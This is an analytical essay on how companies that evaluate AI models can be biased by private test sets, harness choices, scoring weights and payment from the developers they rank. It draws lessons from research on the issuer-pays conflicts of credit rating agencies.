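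Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the developer learns about the evaluator's preferences each time it sees some of the tasks. If there are F possible tasks and the developer sees k of them in each round, it has seen kt tasks after t rounds, and under the paper's assumptions the limit on the shortfall is 4B × kt/(kt + F). With 400 possible tasks and eight shown per round, the fraction kt/(kt + F) is one-sixth after ten rounds and one-half after fifty. With 32 shown per round, it is 44 percent after ten.

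Showing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score less reliable, since an average over eight tasks has about twice the random error of an average over 32. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep looking for areas they have missed and add tasks there. In their simulations, which used data from the public benchmark MMLU-Pro, the shortfall kept growing if the evaluator never did this, but rose at first and then shrank if it did. The worst results came from showing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

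The model assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest. A commercial evaluator that sells a developer detailed feedback on private tests also reveals what they cover, so the tests may lose their secrecy faster than they do in the model.

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of its index that comes from private test sets from 20 to 40 percent, and said it wanted to make the tests harder for developers to game. It raised the share to 45 percent later that month, when it added AutomationBench-AA.

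It is hard to keep test questions secret from the developer of the model being tested. To test a model through an API, the evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer can record them. A developer that found the questions in its logs could train its next model on them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations such as the SAT, where candidates can take away only what they remember.

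Evaluators can reduce this risk but not remove it. They can keep the answers private, as Artificial Analysis does with CritPt, a set of physics problems. But a developer with the questions could pay physicists to solve them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that by default they do not train on what business customers send through their APIs, but an evaluator cannot check this. Disguised accounts also help, because they make the test questions harder to find among ordinary traffic. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI keeps models that may already have seen the prompts off its private SEAL leaderboards. Arena is less exposed because its visitors keep writing new prompts.

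When test questions are secret, outsiders cannot check the results. Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators hide a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answers, but publish its design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They consider the face-recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, a good precedent, because the agency keeps the images secret but publishes its protocols and detailed results.

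The proposal is sensible, but the paper is unclear about whether scoring methods should be public. It counts the method of combining scores as content, which should be kept private, but elsewhere says evaluators should disclose their scoring criteria. Buyers need to know the weights to interpret an index, so a commercial evaluator should probably publish them, even if developers then focus on the most heavily weighted tests. Publishing the design also would not reveal whether an evaluator had marked a customer's answers generously. The government agency does not have this problem because none of the companies it tests are its customers.

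### Harness and settings

The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which an evaluator gives a model a test. A clear example of its effect is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instruction. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not depend on the developer, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long task.

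OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. Astra's 99.9 percent score may be useful to customers who build on OpenAI's software, because they get those features. But comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit the model with a difference that comes partly from the software around it.

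A common harness can still be unfair, since it may suit one model better than another. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its main index, Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. For its separate index of coding agents, it ran Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's Muse Code (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra scored 59.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the main index and 56 percent in the coding index. The harness may explain the gap, but so could random variation.

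Prompting can reverse a ranking. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it said its largest version, Gemini Ultra, had beaten GPT-4 by 90.0 percent to 86.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Google's technical report showed that the two companies had used different methods. GPT-4 had seen five worked examples and answered once. Gemini had reasoned through each question 32 times and given the most common answer if enough of its attempts agreed. With GPT-4's method, Gemini scored 83.7 percent and lost. With Gemini's method, GPT-4 scored 87.3 percent, and Gemini won by a smaller margin.

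Google's method used 32 attempts, though people often call it 32-shot prompting, which would normally mean 32 worked examples. The founders of Artificial Analysis cited the Gemini comparison when explaining why they run their own tests, according to the episode notes on the podcast site Podverse.

Developers now also let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis tested Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 at several of these settings and found that the choice could decide which one won:

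| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | 48 |
| Xhigh | 52 | 45 |
| High | 51 | not listed |
| Medium | 50 | not listed |
| Low | 46 | not listed |

Muse Spark at its highest setting beats Astra at its lowest by two points, but Astra wins by five when both use their highest. Matching the settings does not make the comparison equal, because each developer defines its own. Comparing models at a similar cost would be fairer to a buyer. Astra at its lowest setting scored 46 at $0.82 per task, slightly better than Muse Spark at xhigh, which scored 45 at $1.37.

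Even a standardised test leaves some settings to the developer. Artificial Analysis promises "identical conditions" for all models, but it runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and some models work badly at an unsuitable one, so the exception is reasonable. However, it gives a small advantage to developers that have searched for the best value for their model.

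### Repeated runs and their cost

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and averages the 198 results. Astra scored 59.1 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0 percent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, luck alone would typically move each score by about 3.5 points and the gap between them by about 5. The true figures are probably smaller, because a model will pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. The seven-point lead is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that Astra is better at these 66 tasks, and weaker evidence that it is better at command-line work in general.

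An evaluator that runs each model only once is more likely to report an accidental winner. Running a favoured model repeatedly and publishing only its best score would be cheating. The number of runs also varies between tests. Artificial Analysis runs the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase only once per model, although no benchmark has more weight in the current index.

Repeating tests costs money. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 in 2025 running seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and $109 on GPT-4o, which does not. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 a full run of the new version of the index cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting and $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5.

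The cost has since risen. In September, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. In June, the firm had described this figure as the total bill divided by the number of tasks. Six of the ten benchmarks in the September index together contained about 1,200 tasks, so if the method had not changed, a full run cost at least $3,900 for Astra and $9,200 for Fable 5.1.

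A company worth hundreds of millions of dollars can easily afford this, but a university group that wants to check its results may not be able to. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* argues that as costs rise, fewer outsiders will confirm or challenge developers' claims, and calls on the industry to support independent evaluators. The same argument applies to evaluators, whose mistakes will last longer if nobody else can afford to repeat their tests. DeepLearning.AI published the article, which discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

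### Scoring the answers

Software can score some answers without any judgement. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a model passes a task if the files it leaves behind pass a set of automatic checks. Software cannot score a business report this way, so evaluators ask people or other language models to judge it.

Artificial Analysis uses models from the companies it ranks as judges. For AA-Briefcase, a panel of one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model compares pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation, with one panel member deciding each comparison. The firm says that using a panel reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards its own model family. In January 2026, it used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, for a similar benchmark called GDPval-AA, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, but GPT-5.2 still came first.

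A panel with one judge model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google balances any bias among those three companies. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have no model on the panel, so they remain at a disadvantage if judges favour models from their own families.

Evaluators also have to decide how much to penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. In January, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 percent correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 percent. Gemini was also much readier to guess. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a false answer to 88 percent, compared with 58 percent for Claude. (The reported scores only add up if the "hallucination rate" means this.)

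With one point for a right answer and one point off for a wrong one, Gemini led Claude by 13 to 10 in January. The current index scores the two separately, giving a weight of 10 percent to accuracy and 5 percent to avoiding false answers. Under those weights, Claude leads on the same answers, with 6.4 points of the index (4.3 + 2.1) to Gemini's 6.0 (5.4 + 0.6).

### The arena rating

Arena turns its visitors' votes into a rating for each model, in such a way that the difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

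P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. If they are equal, the power of ten is 1 and each model should win half the votes. If A leads by 50 points, the power is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75 of the votes, or about 57 percent. If A leads by 400 points, it should win ten votes out of eleven. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change these predictions.

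On Arena, a 50-point lead predicts that 43 percent of votes will go to the other model. Many leads are much smaller. A 10-point lead predicts 51.4 percent of votes for the leader, and it would take about 4,800 direct votes between the two models to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence, compared with about 200 for a 50-point lead. Arena can also use each model's votes against other opponents, which helps when two models have rarely been compared directly.

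Arena's formula weights every vote equally, so the result depends on who votes and what they ask. A model that writes the kind of answer Arena's visitors like will do well, even if lawyers or programmers would choose differently. How Arena distributes battles among models also matters, because a model with more battles has a more precise rating.

### Weights that reverse a ranking

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 60 on a writing test, while model B scores 75 and 78. With equal weights, A averages 75 and B averages 76.5, so B leads. If coding counts for 60 percent and writing for 40, A scores 54 + 24 = 78 and B scores 45 + 31.2 = 76.2, so A leads. The two tie when coding counts for about 54.5 percent. An evaluator can defend a weight slightly above or below that figure, and can therefore justify ranking either model first.

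When tests use different scales, a test's effect on the index depends on how its scores are converted as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase gives models ratings similar to Arena's, and Artificial Analysis converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. In September, Astra led OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 points on this test, which under Arena's formula would mean winning about 62 percent of comparisons. After the conversion and the 15 percent weight, that lead adds about 0.6 points to the index. The lead would have added 1.3 points if the firm had divided by 1,000.

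A single total also hides differences that may matter to a buyer, such as a business that wants help with documents rather than physics. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26 overall on version 5.0 of the index, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

Artificial Analysis changed its index nine times in 2026, including small corrections. The table shows the changes that affected scores most and the leading models under each version.

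| Version | In use from | Main change | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three benchmarks replaced | GPT-5.2 51, Claude Opus 4.5 49, Gemini 3 Pro 48 |
| 4.1 | June | More weight on tasks that models carry out by themselves | Claude Fable 5 60, Claude Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55 |
| 4.1.1 | August | New grader models | Claude Opus 5 63 |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added; GPQA Diamond removed | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
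| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA replaced two older benchmarks | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| 5.0 | October | Three benchmarks added, four removed; each category weighted 25 percent | Gemini 4 Carbon 59, Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 |

The version 5.0 scores come from a table in which Google DeepMind compared its own Gemini 4 models with rivals. Fable 5.1 scores 49 in that table. If Google used the best setting for each model, Astra and Fable went from a tie to an eight-point gap in about a month. The benchmarks dropped in version 5.0 include SciCode, on which Fable had beaten Astra.

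Artificial Analysis had good reasons to change its tests, since the best models had nearly perfect scores on some of the old ones and public questions may have leaked into training. None of this suggests that it chose tests to help OpenAI. But the choice of tests can help a developer more than months of work on its model, and an evaluator has to make that choice while developers are paying it for other services.

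Scores from different versions of a test suite are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but 51 in September, because the tests had become harder. Top scores had also fallen in January, from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. A developer could create a lead of 12 points or more by quoting an old score for its own model and a new one for a rival's, even though both scores would be accurate.

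### Publishing the result

The date on which a firm updates its test can also favour a developer. Artificial Analysis says that it "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" while developers launched major models in the summer of 2026. This made the new models easier to compare with earlier ones, but the firm scored them on an older test that developers had had longer to prepare for.

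In some industries, sellers can stop customers from publishing comparisons. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a benchmark of database systems on which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause. Databricks dropped its own in 2021 and called such clauses anti-competitive. These clauses hurt buyers most, because the companies with the worst results have the strongest reason to refuse permission.

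Developers of language models have worried more about imitation than about bad reviews. In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbade customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. A company that only publishes scores of the output does not obviously break this rule, but one that also trains models might.

The cloud services that resell models have had terms closer to a DeWitt clause. In 2025 Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services let customers publish benchmark results only if they disclosed everything needed to repeat the test, and both reserved the right to test the customer's products in return. These conditions are much milder than Oracle's, and they would expose a careless or dishonest comparison. But read strictly, they would also prevent an evaluator from publishing scores from a secret benchmark run through those services, since nobody can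 repeat a test without the questions.

Developers can also refuse to sell access to their models. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI had broken its terms. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety testing, which it called standard practice in the industry. Anthropic thus presented this access as an industry custom that it chose to respect. An evaluator that depends on the same custom has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer it ranks.

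## How payment by the rated company can bias results, and when reputation prevents it

Evaluators make many choices on which fair-minded people could differ, often while the developers they rank are paying them. This money can bias a published comparison in three ways. An evaluator can shade a result by reporting that a customer's model did better than the tests suggest. A customer can go ratings shopping by getting several results and publishing only the best. An evaluator can also design its tests around what its customers' models do well.

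Only shading requires a dishonest evaluator, which might mark a customer's answers generously or repeat a run that went badly and report only the second result. Ratings shopping works even if every evaluator is honest, because the customer picks the most favorable rating. An evaluator that designs tests to suit its customers may also be sincere. It may believe that coding is the most important skill, partly because most of the people it talks to work for developers whose models write good code.

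An evaluator that cares about its reputation has a strong reason not to adjust scores in a client's favor, because an outsider could repeat the test and publish a different score. This risk does much less to stop companies from shopping for the most favorable evaluator, or evaluators from designing tests that suit a client, because the published scores are accurate in both cases.

### Why a patient evaluator stays honest

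People consult a ranking because they believe it reflects quality. If they learned that first place was for sale, they would stop consulting it, and companies would have no reason to pay for first place. An evaluator that sells one customer a better result therefore risks its future income from all its customers. A firm that expects to be in business for many years usually has more to lose this way than a single customer can offer.

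Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* applies this argument to Arena, whose paid tests use the same voters and scoring as its public leaderboard. Sacra thinks Arena is more exposed than Surge AI or Mercor, which publish benchmarks mainly to help sell something else.

Credit rating agencies have long defended themselves by citing the importance of their reputations. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) gives several examples. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". In June 2007 an analyst reported S&P's claim that reputation mattered more to it than revenue. That year the agencies began to downgrade large numbers of mortgage-backed securities they had rated highly.

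The argument depends on a few quantities. Let G be the extra profit that an evaluator earns by pleasing a client with a false result, d the chance that outsiders find out, and V the value of all the business the evaluator expects from next year onwards. The discount factor δ converts next year's money into today's, so if δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Suppose that exposure would end the business. Honesty then pays when the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the gain:

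d × δ × V ≥ G

Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $10 million every year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its business is worth V = $10 million/(1 − 0.9) = $100 million. If biasing a result carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would end all future profits, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × $100 million = $4.5 million. The firm would therefore gain by biasing a result for a client that offers $6 million in extra profit, but not for one that offers $2 million.

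This works only if the evaluator puts enough weight on future business. If δ were 0.5, its future business would be worth only $20 million, and any client worth more than $500,000 could buy a result. The table keeps δ at 0.9 and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of future business (V) | Expected loss from cheating | Can the $2 million client buy a result? | Can the $6 million client? |
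|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $4.5 million | No | Yes |
| Chance of exposure is 10 percent | $100 million | $9 million | No | No |
| Profit grows by 5 percent a year | $182 million | $8.2 million | No | No |
| Profit lasts only three more years | $27 million | $1.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| A new competitor halves the profit | $50 million | $2.25 million | No | Yes |
| Only 40 percent of business leaves after exposure | $100 million | $1.8 million | Yes | Yes |

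A firm in a growing market has more reason to be honest, as long as it expects the growth to last. If it expects the growth to end soon, its current customers are worth more to it than its future ones, and it has an incentive to profit from its reputation by being dishonest.

### The same condition in a model of rating agencies

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive a similar condition for rating agencies. In their model, an agency privately learns whether an investment is probably good or probably bad, then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and it never wants to publish a bad one, so the agency earns nothing from an honest bad rating. The agency inflates the rating whenever its fee is larger than the expected loss from damaging its reputation.

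In this model, investors catch the agency if it privately thought an investment was bad, rated it good, and the investment then defaulted. Suppose the agency's private judgement is right 80 percent of the time and a quarter of bad investments default. An agency that lies in this way then has a 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, chance of being caught. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme. A real agency can say that it made an honest mistake.

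Rating inflation also requires investors who believe the ratings. Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives and ignore an inflated rating, while others trust every rating. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

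A good record does not guarantee that a rating agency will stay honest. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, whose work Bolton and colleagues discuss, show that an agency may repeatedly build trust by reporting accurately and then use that trust to sell inflated ratings.

### What a few large customers change

The $6 million client in the example offered a one-off gain. A regular customer can threaten to leave for good, which would cost the evaluator much more. Suppose one customer supplies 10 percent of the evaluator's profit and will leave if it does not get a better result. Refusing would cost the evaluator $10 million, made up of $1 million this year and later profits worth $9 million today. Cheating once has an expected cost of $4.5 million, so the evaluator gives in. Any customer that supplies more than 4.5 percent of the profit could get a better result once by making the same threat.

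A customer that has received one favour will probably ask for another. If the evaluator cheats for that customer every year and runs a 5 percent risk of exposure each time, its business is worth about $69 million rather than $100 million. Losing the customer is therefore better unless that customer supplies more than 31 percent of the evaluator's profit. An evaluator with ten equal customers would refuse to cheat for one of them every year, but an evaluator with three would agree.

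However, large customers also know a great deal about each other's models, which discourages shading. If an evaluator favours one of three rival developers, the other two have staff who can repeat the tests and a reason to complain. If their scrutiny raised the yearly chance of exposure from 5 to 10 percent, a customer would need to supply 47 percent of the evaluator's profit to buy a permanent favour. Developers that are small or publish their models for free have less money to spend on checking, so shading is most likely to favour paying customers over developers that pay nothing.

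Bolton and colleagues find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that returns often or has large issues to rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few customers provided much of the business of agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities. In a sample of subprime deals that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 80 percent of the business. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan which found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to larger issuers of these securities.

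Payment for a separate service can create the same pressure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They warn that the small organisations that assess AI models could come to depend on regular contracts from a single developer. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed after the scandal, as the reputation argument predicts, but the prospect of that punishment had not been enough to keep it honest.

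### How shopping biases honest ratings

In a 2009 theory of ratings shopping, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why bond ratings had become inflated only recently, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They assumed that each agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast of an asset's value and that issuers can choose which forecast to publish. If the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing. If it is complex, their forecasts differ more, and the highest is further above the true value. On this account, ratings became inflated because assets became more complex, without any agency having to lower its standards.

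Suppose a model deserves a score of 50 and evaluators' honest scores follow a bell curve centered on 50. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the highest of three independent scores averages 50.8. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it averages 53.4. The upward bias grows in proportion to how much the evaluators disagree.

Shopping also distorts comparisons when some developers do more of it than others. With the same 4-point error, a developer that publishes the best of five scores for this model will show 54.7 on average. A rival that buys and publishes a single score for a model whose true score is 53 will show 53 on average, so the worse model will usually look better. Buyers could correct for this only if they knew how many scores each developer had bought.

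Bond issuers did shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, as saying in 2008 that there was "a lot of rating shopping". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

More competition between evaluators gives customers more room to shop for a good rating. Suppose two agencies each independently judge correctly 80 percent of the time. With one agency, a bad investment has a 20 percent chance of an honest but mistaken good rating. With two, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36 percent, and the issuer can choose to publish only the good rating. Under the assumptions in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a market with two honest agencies serves investors and issuers less well overall than a market with one honest agency, but better than a market with one agency that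 inflates its ratings.

Agencies can prevent shopping by rating everything. According to Becker and Milbourn, Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer therefore gains nothing by refusing to pay. Agencies could not do this for mortgage-backed securities, because they needed information that only the issuer could provide.

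Free public leaderboards can publish scores for released language models even when developers would rather hide them, as Moody's and S&P do with corporate bond ratings. They do not help with unreleased models, because the developer controls access and an evaluator that keeps private tests confidential cannot publish an unwelcome score.

Inflated ratings and ratings shopping, in which issuers suppress bad ratings, need different remedies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which issuers would pay before seeing a rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, because the fee no longer depends on the rating. Issuers can still suppress a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend that agencies disclose every rating an issuer orders.

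Even both rules together would have a drawback, because an agency that has already received its fee has less reason to spend money on getting the answer right. Bolton and colleagues therefore think a regulator might also have to check its methods.

### Tests that suit the customers

Design bias is the hardest kind to detect, because there is no obviously correct test to compare an evaluator's test with. Each section of an evaluator's published work could be accurate and reproducible even if the evaluator consistently chose subjects that favour the companies that pay it.

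This bias could arise without any evaluator intending it. Suppose five evaluators sincerely disagree about which skills matter and build their tests accordingly. Developers will tend to buy from the evaluators whose tests their models do well on, because those results are more useful in a launch. Those evaluators grow, while the others struggle to pay for new benchmarks. After a few years, the most prominent tests would suit the largest customers, even though no evaluator had changed a test to please them.

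A customer can also influence the design of a firm's public index by commissioning a benchmark. If the firm builds a good coding benchmark to one client's specification, it can reasonably add that benchmark to the index with little extra work, and the addition could decide a close ranking.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with language models. The closest source is *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about evaluations of safety and risk. It argues that the largest developers hold the information and access that evaluators need, and so largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. This is plausible for private tests of unreleased models but less convincing for public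 benchmarks, which evaluators can run by paying for access like any other customer.

Reputation offers little protection here, because an outsider can show that an evaluator marked an answer wrongly but can only argue that an index should contain less coding. If d is close to zero, so is the expected loss, however much the evaluator's future business is worth.

### When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers

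Economists have tested some of these ideas on bonds, where rating agencies have changed who pays them. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. For about four years, the two agencies often rated the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it tended to rate the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances could not explain the change, because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout.

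The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to about one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise cut the interest rate on the affected bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars, so issuers had good reason to care about even a small improvement.

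The rise was limited to bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is the strongest part of the evidence that S&P was trying to please its new customers, because it would probably have raised ratings more evenly if it had simply decided that its standards were too strict.

The study does not establish whether the higher ratings were less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, in which case the switch partly corrected an error. The evidence also comes from one change at one agency. In 1975, soon after the switch, the SEC created an official category of recognised agencies, which made their ratings more valuable to issuers. The new rules also affected Moody's, so comparing the two agencies accounts for them unless they changed S&P's behaviour more.

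In a ranking of language models, which scores rose would matter more than how much they rose. If an evaluator added two points to every model's score, the order would stay the same and no developer would gain, but adding two points only for its best customers would change the order.

### When Fitch became a serious competitor

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when rating agencies with valuable reputations faced more competition. Moody's and S&P had dominated the rating of corporate bonds until Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew through mergers and new business. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in one group of transport industries.

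This unevenness allowed Becker and Milbourn to compare industries where competition increased a lot with industries where it increased little. They judged the quality of Moody's and S&P ratings from 1995 to 2006 in three ways.

Ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A typical increase (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) came with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence weakened. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

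Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded and to default. In one version of the analysis, in industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The industries where Fitch grew fastest do not seem to have been unusually hard to rate. When Becker and Milbourn predicted defaults from companies' accounts, the predictions were just as accurate where Fitch was strong. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to industries' profits or demand for debt. Shopping for the best rating is unlikely to explain the decline in rating quality, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond anyway.

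Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits of Moody's and S&P, which made a good reputation less worth protecting. In the table, a competitor that halves the evaluator's profit likewise reduces the expected loss from cheating from $4.5 million to $2.25 million.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved features of each industry, and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite earlier work by Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002.

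Results from other markets are mixed. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the specialist agency A.M. Best. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another smaller agency, did.

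Competition can also make reputation a stronger deterrent by giving disappointed customers somewhere else to go. In the table, an evaluator that would lose only 40 percent of its business after exposure could profitably sell a result to the $2 million client. A good competitor might raise that loss to 100 percent, but it would also take some of the evaluator's profit. Which effect is larger depends on the market, so the bond evidence does not show that new evaluators of language models would make existing ones less honest.

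### When users pay

One alternative is to charge the people who use the ratings. Credit rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, but this was a problem because customers shared the ratings they bought. Becker and Milbourn cite the economist Lawrence White, who noted that agencies began charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread.

Copying can make a rating unprofitable to produce, even when it is worth more to investors than it costs. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 50 investors, or $250,000 in total. If all 50 pay $5,000 each, the agency makes a $150,000 profit. If 40 of them read a copy without paying, which economists call free riding, the agency collects only $50,000 and has no reason to produce the rating.

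Evaluators of language models would find it even harder to stop buyers from sharing results, since a ranking of 20 models fits in a screenshot. They can still charge for advice or for tests on a customer's own data, which are less useful to other people. But a customer who pays for a private test isn't paying for the public ranking, so the evaluator has to fund the ranking another way.

Reputation is more likely to prevent bias when users pay than when the rated companies do, because most users are small customers. At about $5,000 a year per seat, an evaluator would need 1,200 single-seat subscribers to replace $6 million of revenue from one developer. None of those subscribers could sway a result by threatening to leave.

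Users also have a stake in ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that investors who already hold a bond may want its rating to stay high, especially if accounting rules would force them to report a loss after a downgrade. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that rating quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Investors who are about to buy have the opposite interest, since a low rating makes a bond cheaper. This may partly explain why S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors were paying.

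A business that has spent a year building products on one developer's model is in a similar position to an investor who already holds a bond. Its managers would be embarrassed if an evaluator ranked that model poorly, and some might prefer to subscribe to an evaluator whose rankings reassured them. These preferences would probably partly cancel out, because different businesses depend on different models.

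The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-pays, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage-related securities of the 2008 crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This is weak evidence against inflated ratings, because an agency could raise every rating by two steps without changing the order. But it suggests that issuer-pays ratings can contain useful information.

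Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ample evidence shows agencies inflate ratings to win business from issuers who shop around. But he argues from a historical test that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings more accurate. An agency with no reason to inflate ratings may still have little reason to work hard on them.

### Where the comparison with bonds fails

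A bond eventually defaults or does not. Finding out may take ten or twenty years, and a single default proves little, but over thousands of bonds an agency's errors become visible. Becker and Milbourn could check how well S&P's ratings predicted default because they knew which companies had later defaulted. No comparable event shows whether a language model's rating was accurate. One customer may find the model excellent for contracts while another finds it useless for Hindi, and both may be right. The developer will usually have replaced the model before anyone could determine how accurate the rating was.

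Hong and Kacperczyk, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, found that competition among stock analysts had good effects, unlike competition in corporate bond ratings. This could be because analysts make short-term predictions that clients can soon check, or because their income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations.

Users of language models get quicker feedback than bondholders because they can try the product. If an evaluator put a very poor model at the top of its leaderboard, thousands of people would notice within days. Rival developers would notice sooner and publish their own tests. A gross distortion is therefore likely to be exposed.

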